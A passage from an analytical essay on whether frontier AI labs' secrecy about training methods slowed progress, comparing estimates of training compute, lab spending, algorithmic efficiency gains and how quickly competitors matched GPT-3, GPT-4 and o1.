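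The figure for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced but did not release to the public, is speculation by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He based it on Anthropic's overall supply of compute. Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), his list of guesses from the same month, warns that some are "highly speculative".

A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *My picture of the present in AI* estimates how much compute Anthropic could have used for one training run. The commenter assumed that a lab with one or two gigawatts of computing in late 2025 could devote 300 megawatts to one run, enough for about 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At top speed, those chips would perform 4 × 10^20 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. Three months at 40% of that speed gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. The estimate isn't evidence of how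 much compute Anthropic actually used. Nesov, in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives the same number for the later Claude Mythos 5, also as a guess.

The growth rate also depends on how operations of different precision are counted. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, but Epoch counts them equally. If Anthropic used 8-bit arithmetic for Mythos Preview and OpenAI used 16-bit for GPT-4, counting two 8-bit operations as one would cut the growth rate from 3.5 to 2.8.

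The apparent slowdown in training compute growth, from 4.5 to 3.5 times a year, is too small to trust. If GPT-4 took 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 2.1 × 10^25, compute grew 4.0 times a year before its release and 3.9 times a year after it.

Epoch's own trend is steeper than any of these rates. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold. The trend follows the five largest models at any time, whereas the table compares individual models, and GPT-3 was unusually large for its time. According to Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models*, GPT-2 used less than 10^23 FLOP, and the first language model trained with roughly that much was Google's Meena, earlier in 2020 than GPT-3. Epoch's trend has risen about 10,000-fold. If it is now near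 10^27 FLOP, it started near 10^23, a third of GPT-3's compute. Mythos Preview could therefore be on the trend even though compute grew less than fivefold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview. But Epoch fits one rate to the whole period, so its trend can't show whether growth changed in 2023.

The largest models were often not the best ones. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Its examples include Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, and what Anthropic told Mollick supports the estimate for Claude. The first model Epoch put above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Some developers used more compute without clearly better results, as Meta did with Llama 4 Behemoth.

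The training compute of the best models rose threefold in the two and a half years from GPT-4 to September 2025, or less than 1.6-fold a year. At the earlier pace of 4.5-fold a year, it would have risen 43-fold. Growth in training compute therefore contributed far less to progress in the first years after labs stopped publishing model details than it had between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and better methods and longer computation at answer time must have supplied most of the gains.

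### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Before GPT-5, OpenAI raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT model. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. OpenAI did not disclose either model's training compute, and the explanation that follows is Epoch's.

Until September 2024, labs typically used about 100 times as much compute to pretrain a model to predict text as they used for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models made post-training much more productive, and Epoch estimates that a lab could now reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch's example, the cost of pretraining falls from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training stays at $2 million. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

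Larger pretraining runs still helped, but researchers had found cheaper ways to improve a model. tmychow used Meta's Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to predict how much GPT-4.5 should gain from its extra compute, and GPT-4.5 did at least as well as predicted.

That explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with less compute, but OpenAI could presumably have done better by applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks it didn't have time. Reinforcement learning takes many experiments and a large supply of good problems, and the experiments are slower and more expensive with a bigger model. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023. So OpenAI took a smaller model, scaled up its post-training as far as it could, and released it as GPT-5. Smaller models are also cheaper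 to run, though Epoch wasn't sure how much that mattered.

Labs could not keep making these savings for long. By one estimate, they could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining compute in eight months, and tripling it after that would double the run's total compute. Epoch therefore expected training runs to start growing again, and GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. The guesses for the Mythos models, if roughly right, fit that forecast.

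Since 2024, pretraining compute has been a poor guide to how good a model is. Nesov thinks that GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5.1 probably came from one pretraining run. If so, OpenAI's models improved greatly between May 2024 and November 2025 without a new pretraining run. Labs can also use a large model to generate training data for a smaller one, and it isn't clear whether the smaller model's compute total should then include the compute for the larger one.

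Reasoning models also use much of their compute after training, when they answer questions. Generating a token takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 6 × 10^13 FLOP to write 300 tokens and a hundred times as much to write 30,000. The same model may solve a problem in the longer attempt that it gets wrong in the shorter one. Recent benchmark scores therefore depend partly on compute that training estimates don't include.

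### Chips during the pause after GPT-4

The frontier barely moved in the year after GPT-4's release, possibly because labs were waiting for larger clusters. OpenAI has disclosed how much electrical power its computing used at the end of each year, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts this into the equivalent number of H100 chips. The right-hand column below assumes each chip has a top speed of 10^15 operations a second and reaches 40% of it.

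| End of year | OpenAI's compute, in H100 equivalents | Days to train a model with ten times GPT-4's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 103,000 | 59 |
| 2024 | 386,000 | 16 |
| 2025 | 1,743,000 | 3.5 |

At the end of 2023, training a model with ten times GPT-4's compute would have taken two months on all the chips OpenAI was using, including those that ran ChatGPT, or four months on half of them. A year later, a run of that size was much more manageable, and OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which used about that much compute, in February 2025. The timing suggests that limited hardware delayed the next big model, regardless of how much OpenAI's researchers could read about their rivals' work.

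The supply of new chips was still growing, however. Epoch found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. OpenAI started from a small base, and the computing power a dollar could buy barely rose until mid-2024. Transformer reported that only xAI's Colossus centre in Memphis was thought large enough for a training run using around 100 times GPT-4's compute, and that spreading a run over several sites is less efficient.

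### What the labs and cloud companies spend

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a frontier training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year, while the computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. Together, these rates imply that training compute grew slightly more than fivefold a year, which matches Epoch's trend, and that about three-quarters of the growth, on a logarithmic scale, came from higher spending. Epoch also found that spending was the main cause of growth since 2010, a period in which training compute rose 4.4-fold a year. If Claude Mythos Preview really took 10^27 FLOP, its final run would have cost about $1 billion at Grok 4's price per operation, or around $700 million after allowing for better chips.

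The length of frontier training runs has also grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Epoch thinks runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile and expects labs to reach that limit around 2027. After that, labs would have to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

Labs spend only a small part of their compute budgets on final training runs, since they also have to run experiments and serve customers. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic's spending has grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

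The cloud companies that own the data centres spend far more than the labs. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put expected capital spending by the largest of them at nearly $700 billion for 2026, some of it for leases and power contracts that will provide capacity later. In June, Epoch found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter.

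Labs have promised even larger sums over longer periods. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic made compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Much of that money is for future years. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so many of the sites that companies began in 2026 will not be used to train a model until 2028.

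### Did secrecy attract the money?

Investors may have funded some of this growth because labs could keep their discoveries to themselves, but the evidence is indirect. In the earlier hypothetical example, the benefits of secrecy outweighed its drawbacks only if it raised compute growth from fourfold to sixfold a year. The largest real training runs grew no faster after GPT-4 than before it, though growth might have been slower if labs had kept publishing, since each step up costs more than the last.

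Spending on chips did surge, and customer demand is the more obvious reason. The sixfold growth in 2023 followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, report that OpenAI's annualised revenue grew from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in three months. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, revenue and funding have let the two companies add compute faster than the world as a whole.

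Some of that revenue may depend on secrecy. If Anthropic had published how it trains its coding models, competitors could have offered similar models and pushed prices down, leaving Anthropic with less to spend on chips.

Loans for Anthropic's new data centres suggest that lenders don't rely only on a lab's lead. The company announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, including $34.5 billion for chips. Broadcom, which profits when customers install those chips, agreed to cover most of the possible losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying. Google gave similar support for $15.2 billion of loans to build the data centres. The chips and buildings also serve as collateral.

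With that protection, most of the lenders don't need Anthropic to stay ahead of its competitors. But one group lent $4.5 billion, less than a tenth of the total, without Broadcom's support. It charges 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt. These lenders can recover their money only from Anthropic's payments or from selling the chips, so they have the most reason to care whether competitors can copy Anthropic's methods.

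Meta shows that a company can invest heavily in AI without keeping its models private. It released the weights of its Llama models for years, and Epoch estimates that its main AI lab had the equivalent of about a million H100s at the end of 2025, more than half as many as OpenAI. But Meta could pay for the chips with advertising revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic have to persuade investors that their models will earn enough to pay for theirs, so secrecy probably matters more to their funding than it did to Meta's.

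## Algorithmic efficiency before and after disclosure ended

If withholding methods slowed AI, gains in algorithmic efficiency should have weakened first, because labs had less of one another's work to build on. By the best-known estimate for the years up to 2023, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 2.7 each year. Estimates for later years range from about 3 to 60, but they aren't good evidence of a speed-up because the later studies measured different things. None of the estimates is precise enough to show a moderate change in 2023.

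### The trend up to 2023

In May 2020, OpenAI researchers Hernandez and Brown (2020) reported in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that the compute needed to match the best image classifier of 2012 had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. They thought efficiency was straightforward to measure and hoped that reporting it would become a norm. They suggested that gains of only twofold every five years would count as a slowdown. Regular reports of this kind might have settled whether frontier progress slowed, but the leading labs have since stopped publishing the training compute needed to produce them. Outsiders therefore have to infer efficiency from whatever models they have data on.

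Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, made the standard estimate for language models. They gathered 231 models from 2012 to 2023 for which they knew the size, the amount of training data and the error on one of three standard collections of text. They started from the scaling law in DeepMind's Chinchilla paper:

L = L₀ + p/N^α + q/D^β

Here L is the average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and L₀ is the error that no amount of scaling removes. The other symbols are constants. Ho and colleagues then assumed that better methods work like extra parameters and extra data, so they replaced N and D with

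N × e^(g(Y − Y₀)) and D × e^(h(Y − Y₀))

where Y is the year a model came out and Y₀ is a base year. If g were 0.3, a model would perform as if it had 35% more parameters than an otherwise identical model from the year before. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so better methods multiply effective compute by e^(g + h) each year.

In the researchers' preferred version of the equation, the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). At that rate, the compute needed fell by a factor of 2^(12/8.4), or 2.7, a year (interval 1.8 to 6.3). They tried about 90 versions, and pooling the ten best gives a similar central rate but a far wider interval, from 1.6 to 256 times a year. Epoch AI reports that an update to the data also widened the interval around the main estimate, to between 1.5 and 64 times a year.

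The total, g + h, is more certain than either part. When the fit makes one larger, it makes the other smaller, so it can't show whether labs were getting more out of each parameter or each token. This matters here because training data is one of the things labs now disclose least.

To check whether the rate had changed, Ho and colleagues split their data at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after each date, but only the 2017 split made a large difference, and they warned that the test could easily miss a smaller change. They also wrote that their model can't reliably measure progress over short periods. Their data stop in 2023, just when the effects of secrecy might have begun, and cover only pretraining. The study therefore excludes the later gains from reasoning models, which came mostly from post-training.

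Adding newer models to the same equation wouldn't necessarily help, because the equation assumes that every lab has equally good methods in a given year, and secrecy makes that assumption less accurate. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains how the assumption distorts the estimate. Labs decide how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. If labs with better methods also train larger models, the equation attributes some of the gains from those methods to scale. The estimated rate of progress could therefore change around 2023 because that error changed, even if efficiency kept growing at the same rate.

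### Most of the measured gain came from two published ideas

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models themselves for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most improvements individually reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

The efficiency gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains predicts that a modern model would be 21.7 times as efficient as the older kind, but the actual figure at small scale was 7.9. Therefore, if two labs had each tripled their efficiency with private methods, publishing everything might give each of them noticeably less than a ninefold gain, even if they had no methods in common.

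Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of many sizes to see whether the gains depended on scale. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, the previous standard design for language models. The transformer's error falls faster than the LSTM's as compute rises, so its advantage grows. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly weak level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They extrapolated to the compute of typical notable models in 2023 and got the following breakdown.

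| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla's rebalancing of model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360× | 100% |

The total implies a 2.1-fold gain per year from 2012 to 2023, slightly below the estimate by Ho and colleagues. It is very uncertain because the results were extrapolated to about 100,000 times the compute of the largest experiment. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two designs' scaling rates by a quarter, the total ranged from 485 to almost 36,000.

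If the breakdown is roughly right, it supports the argument that secrecy slows progress, because withholding one major idea can do more harm than withholding dozens of small improvements. By that breakdown, almost nine-tenths of the measured gain came from two published ideas, Google's transformer and DeepMind's Chinchilla. At 2.1-fold a year, Chinchilla alone equaled about 21 months of efficiency gains. A lab that never learned of it would have kept using almost four times as much compute as it needed.

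But the same breakdown makes it hard to say what normal progress looks like. On this account, the gains of two- or threefold a year came unevenly, from one very large discovery in 2017 (the transformer), a smaller one in 2022, and a long series of minor ones. Several years without another discovery as large as the transformer would not be unusual, whether or not labs were publishing.

Measured efficiency gains also depend on the baseline. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, so efficiency measured against an LSTM can rise for years without any new invention. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this effect alone adds about 63% a year when compute grows 4.1-fold a year. Measured against an ordinary modern transformer, the same series of models shows no efficiency gain.

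This automatic gain shrinks when compute grows more slowly. The training compute of the best models grew less than 1.6-fold a year between GPT-4 and September 2025. On the same relationship, the gain would be at most 1.6^0.35, or about 18% a year instead of 63%. A measured slowdown in efficiency after 2023 might therefore mean only that labs were increasing the size of their training runs more slowly.

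This account leaves out improvements in data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test. They cite a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, although the researchers who ran it claimed a tenfold gain for their own best dataset. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who also led the 2024 study, now thinks that better data may account for most of the progress. His best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, which would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. The two designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. Labs now filter their data heavily, generate some of it with other models, and spend billions of dollars on it. If Ho is right, secrecy should most affect improvements in data, which are also the least well measured part of progress.

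### Estimates that reach past 2023

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, also estimates efficiency. It uses the equation

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much capability extra compute buys and b is the quality of a model's methods and data. To find k, the researchers used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta trained models of several sizes in the same way, so the differences in their scores should mostly reflect compute. For any other model, b is then whatever compute can't explain.

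On the paper's own scale, which differs from the ECI's, k averaged 0.168. Among the models that set capability records, b rose by 0.297 a year, so efficiency grew by e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold a year. The estimate ranges from 1 to 50, mainly because k differs between the three Llama generations, which together include only 12 models. The second generation's k gives fourfold growth a year, and the third's gives twentyfold. Among the models with the best methods for their time, whether or not they set capability records, the estimate is ninefold a year.

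The researchers also estimated k from every model with a known compute figure, which lowered the rate for record-setting models to 2.7-fold. That matches the estimate by Ho and colleagues for earlier years. But the 2.7-fold figure is biased downwards, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, and the fit attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute.

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used a simpler method. He chose a series of scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score, he found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line to estimate how fast the required compute fell. The median reduction across scores was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 57-fold. Estimates for individual scores ranged from twofold to almost 30,000-fold.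 Scher's overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses prices to estimate efficiency gains. It calculates the cost of running a benchmark on each model, including the extra tokens that reasoning models write, and estimates that the cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. To isolate the effect of better methods, it then looks only at open-weight models, which many companies can offer and so have to sell at close to cost, and adjusts for the falling price of computing. That leaves a gain of about threefold a year. This figure is for the compute needed to answer questions, whereas the other estimates are for training.

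| Estimate | Method | Period | Gain a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Scaling law with terms for time | 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| *Rosetta Stone*, record-setting models | Capability that compute can't explain | To November 2025 | 6× | 1–50× |
| *Rosetta Stone*, models with the best methods | The same | To November 2025 | 9× | 3–40× |
| Scher | Least training compute for a fixed score | March 2023 to September 2025 | 16× or 57× | 2–200×, around a guess of 20× |
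| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running a benchmark at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 3× | 5–10× before the adjustments |

The last two series have no data from before GPT-4. Scher's series begins with GPT-4, the first model in his data to pass each of his four lowest scores, although earlier models had probably passed some of them. The *Rosetta Stone* data go back further, but the paper fits a single rate to the whole period.

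Ho offers a comparison that spans both periods. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, released in 2020, but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. From this, Ho estimates that algorithmic efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year. But that is an average over the whole period, and it would be the same whether efficiency grew steadily or its growth slowed sharply halfway through.

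### Why followers gain faster than leaders

Scher's estimate is many times larger than the one by Ho and colleagues partly because he measured something different, which he calls catch-up. This is how quickly other developers can reach a level that someone has already reached, and Scher notes that it can be much faster than progress at the frontier. The secrecy tax depends on frontier progress, meaning how much further the best lab could get with the same compute.

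One reason is distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's performance and took about 3% of the compute to train. If a lab trains a record-setting model with 10^26 FLOP, and a year later a competitor distils it into an equally good model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the competitor's training run is 20 times as efficient, but only because the larger model already existed. The first lab can't use distillation to beat its own best model. Compute estimates usually count only the smaller run, so the whole saving looks like the result of better methods.

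A competitor can distill a larger model using only its answers, so followers could make rapid gains even if the leading labs kept every training method secret. Followers also benefit from knowing that a level of performance is possible, and they can copy any methods that labs publish.

Catch-up rates also depend on how inefficiently the first model used compute. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in Scher's data to pass one of his higher scores, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed it with far less compute. The difference came from xAI's heavy use of compute rather than from algorithmic progress during that week. When a reader objected that models like Grok 3 were driving the results, Scher removed it and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44, and the median stayed at 16.

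The fairest comparison for followers is in the appendix of the 2024 study, where Ho and colleagues estimated how quickly the compute needed to match three older models had fallen. The rates were 1.7-fold a year for Megatron-LM, 3.3-fold for Gopher and 4.1-fold for GPT-2. Scher's median of 16 is several times higher. The comparison is imperfect because Ho and colleagues measured errors in predicting text, while Scher used benchmark scores, which developers can raise through post-training or by preparing for particular tests. Still, there is no sign that followers' gains slowed after the leading labs stopped explaining their models.

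### Efficiency at the frontier since GPT-4

The *Rosetta Stone* equation can also give a rough estimate of how much efficiency improved between GPT-4 and later frontier models. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on the paper's scale and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a difference of 0.49. GPT-4.5 took about ten times as much compute, which accounts for 0.39 of the difference (0.168 × ln 10). The remaining 0.10 must come from better methods and data, and corresponds to an efficiency gain of about 1.8-fold in two years (e^(0.10/0.168)). The table applies the same calculation to three other models, using the compute estimates from the previous section.

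| Model | Training compute relative to GPT-4 | Efficiency gain since GPT-4 | Gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.3× | 2.7× | 2.2× |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 10× | 1.8× | 1.4× |
| o3 (April 2025) | Under 3× | Over 75× | Over 7.9× |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 24× | 9× | 2.6× |

Two non-reasoning models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.5, showed slower efficiency gains than the 2.7-fold a year that Ho and colleagues found for earlier years. This is the strongest evidence in the efficiency data that secrecy slowed progress, but it is weak. GPT-4 was about half a year ahead of Epoch's trend when it came out, so gains measured from it will look small for a while. The result also depends heavily on k. GPT-4.5's gain rises to 2.5-fold a year with the k value from the third Llama generation and falls to 1.1-fold with the value from the second.

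The two reasoning models did better, and o3 did much better. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of its research, reports that reasoning models were as large an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks. Epoch put the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on difficult science and mathematics questions, while Ho and colleagues had estimated the transformer's at about sevenfold. Some of the reasoning models' gain reflects a shift of computation from training to answering questions.

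OpenAI released the first reasoning model a year and a half after it stopped describing how it built its models, so secrecy evidently didn't prevent a discovery of that size. It is harder to say whether secrecy delayed the discovery, because the work drew on ideas that labs had already published, including the January 2022 paper on getting models to write out their reasoning. More sharing after 2022 might have brought reasoning models sooner, or led several labs to them at once.

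The same calculation for the years before GPT-4 is too uncertain to show whether gains at the frontier slowed. InstructGPT, the tuned version of GPT-3, is 21.2 ECI points behind GPT-4, or about 0.89 on the paper's scale. GPT-4's 68-fold increase in compute accounts for 0.71 of that 0.89, and the rest corresponds to a 2.9-fold gain in efficiency. But Epoch's 90% interval for InstructGPT's score runs from 80 to 112, which implies anything from a rise in efficiency of about 1,500-fold between the two models to a halving.

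### How large a change would be visible?

Suppose secrecy cut efficiency growth from threefold to twofold a year, as in the earlier example. Both rates fall inside the 95% interval of the study by Ho and colleagues, which had 11 years of data, mostly from when papers normally gave a model's size. After three years, efficiency would have risen eightfold instead of 27-fold, a 3.4-fold difference. Even Epoch's most reliable compute estimates can be off by a factor of three, so a comparison of a few models could miss the change.

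A larger sample would average out some of these errors, but labs' secrecy about compute keeps the sample small. Scher left out OpenAI's o1, for example, because he had no good estimate of its training compute. Even capability scores, which don't depend on compute estimates, can mislead. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes simulations in which capabilities improved at a constant rate, yet the paper's method for detecting a change of pace reported an acceleration in 38% of them. An efficiency series also includes errors in compute estimates, so it should be harder to interpret.

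An extreme slowdown would still be visible. Under the growth rates in the earlier example, if secrecy had cut overall progress to two-thirds of the open pace, the low end of Chollet's estimate, efficiency would have grown by only 14% a year, or 1.3-fold over the two years between GPT-4 and o3. The estimated gain for o3 is at least 75-fold, or about 30-fold with the least favourable value of k. Dividing by ten to remove the whole benefit of reasoning still leaves a three- to eightfold gain. So efficiency gains didn't come close to stopping, but they could have been a third lower than with continued publication, or not reduced at all.

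The labs could train small models with their methods from 2020, 2022 and 2025 and compare how much compute each set of methods needs to reach the same performance. This would take little compute and would narrow down how fast algorithmic efficiency has improved. OpenAI similarly used small models to predict GPT-4's performance. The closest available figure from inside a lab is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year in 2025, which *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes.

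Outside estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency was growing had not converged by late 2026. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) needed this rate to model whether AI research could become self-accelerating, and found that published figures differed by an order of magnitude. In his model, knowing the rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the answer, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

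## How quickly withheld methods reached competitors

Withholding a method holds other labs back only until they learn it, rediscover it or find something just as good. Outsiders can't see when that happens, but they can measure how long competitors take to match a new model. Judging by public release dates, competitors matched GPT-4 and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, at least as fast as they had matched GPT-3, even though OpenAI published its method only for GPT-3. But by then there were more competitors, with more chips and experience, so secrecy may still have slowed them down.

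### GPT-3: two years to copy a published model

In 2022 Ben Cottier studied how GPT-3's technology spread, using nine models and advice from about 30 experts. According to his summary, Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, DeepMind had trained a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, but published nothing about it for another year. Naver of South Korea was the first company to announce a model of comparable size and design, HyperClova, 12 months after the GPT-3 paper.

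Meta made the first successful deliberate copy of GPT-3, called OPT-175B. It released the model in May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper, and let approved researchers download the weights. OPT-175B scored about 2% lower than GPT-3 on the 14 benchmarks used to test both models.

Cottier thinks that the cost of compute slowed competitors the most, followed by a shortage of people who could train such large models. He estimates that OpenAI spent $49 million on compute for GPT-3, including experiments and failed runs, and that Meta spent only $6 million on OPT-175B, largely because Meta had newer chips. EleutherAI, an independent research group, tried to replicate GPT-3 from the same paper as Meta, but it couldn't get enough chips and stopped at a model with 20 billion parameters.

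The published details helped EleutherAI and Meta a little. Cottier estimates that copying GPT-3's training settings saved EleutherAI about a month (90% range zero to three months), and that knowing all the settings would reduce the compute needed for a full replication by about 8%. He thinks EleutherAI lost about two months because OpenAI didn't release its training code, and that Meta, which had a larger staff, lost about two weeks.

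Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers. Cottier thinks they mainly needed to learn how useful a model like GPT-3 would be, and how predictably language models improve with scale. If OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor its earlier paper on scaling, he estimates that anyone else would have taken another six months to make either discovery, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. How much attention a lab paid to GPT-3 also mattered. Google took about 18 months to build a better model, more than twice as long as DeepMind, although both could read the same paper.

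These estimates suggest that a list of training settings saves a competitor weeks, while learning of a new idea can save months. GPT-3 contained few new ideas apart from its size, so its history may understate how much time labs lose when a competitor hides a better method. All the developers Cottier studied had published their training details, so he could not compare them with a secretive one. He warns that many of his figures could be off by a factor of ten.

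### GPT-4 and o1

The catch-up lag is the time between a model's release and the release of the first model from another developer that matches it. In the table below, the lags for GPT-4 and o1 are based on Epoch AI's capability scores. The GPT-3 lag uses Cottier's dates and his broader definition of a comparable model.

| OpenAI's model | Training method | First match from another developer | First match with downloadable weights |
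|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | Published | HyperClova, 12 months; Gopher, 19 months | OPT-175B, 23 months |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Withheld | Claude 3 Opus, nearly 12 months | Llama 3.1 405B, 16 months |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | Withheld | DeepSeek-R1, 4 months | DeepSeek-R1, 4 months |
| o1 (December 2024) | Withheld | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 months | Qwen3-235B Thinking, 7 months |

GPT-4's lead is longer when measured from the end of its training, which came 218 days before its release, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). By that measure, OpenAI led for almost 19 months, until the release of Claude 3 Opus. Competitors could not test or learn from GPT-4 during the first seven of those months, and publishing a paper on release day would not have changed that.

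DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1 in January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. R1 scored 139.7, compared with 135.8 for o1-preview and 142.7 for the full o1, which OpenAI had released a month before R1. Matching o1-preview's overall score may not have required OpenAI's reasoning methods, since Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Epoch counts as a non-reasoning model, came within 0.6 points of it in December 2024.

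The lag is longer on tests that focus on reasoning. Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis combined benchmarks such as competition mathematics and expert-level questions into an index on which the best model of the period scores 100. R1 started 12 points behind o1. DeepSeek closed that gap with an updated R1 in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview came out.

DeepSeek also published how it trained R1. It started from a language model that it had already built, DeepSeek-V3, and had it attempt many problems with answers that a computer could check. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same problem. Attempt i earns a reward r, and its advantage over the others is

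A_i = (r_i − mean of all r) / (standard deviation of all r)

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to write text like the right attempts and less likely to write text like the wrong ones. GRPO saves compute because it doesn't need the second large model that some older methods used to judge how well each attempt was going.

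DeepSeek described GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, in a paper in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. At least one workable algorithm was therefore already public. OpenAI's advantage was probably knowing that this kind of training would be worthwhile on a large scale, and the many details that make it work.

The leading labs have continued to match one another quickly. Between December 2024 and April 2026, 11 models set a new record on Epoch's index. The median time before another developer matched the record was 103 days, and lags ranged from 16 days to seven months. Small errors in the scores can change these figures a lot. OpenAI's o3 had the seven-month lag with a score of 147.1, but xAI's Grok 4 scored 146.9 less than three months after o3's release. Counting that as a match would cut o3's lag by more than half.

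### What else changed between the releases

The difference between two lags doesn't measure the effect of secrecy, because the models also differed greatly in how much compute a competitor needed. GPT-4 took an estimated 68 times as much training compute as GPT-3, so a competitor might have needed a long time to match it even with full instructions. R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). That is a fifth of the estimate for GPT-4 and perhaps a tenth of the estimate for o1, and DeepSeek had already used most of it to train V3.

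The number of capable competitors had grown by 2024. In the year after GPT-4's release, only Anthropic passed its score. Within eight months of o1-preview's release, DeepSeek, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Alibaba had all passed that model's score. Having more competitors shortens the lag even if none of them gets faster, because the lag ends when the first one catches up. If each competitor took 20 months on average to match a new model, with times that varied at random (an exponential distribution), the first of two would take ten months on average and the first of five would take four. These invented figures come close to the real fall from 12 months to four without any change in how fast methods spread.

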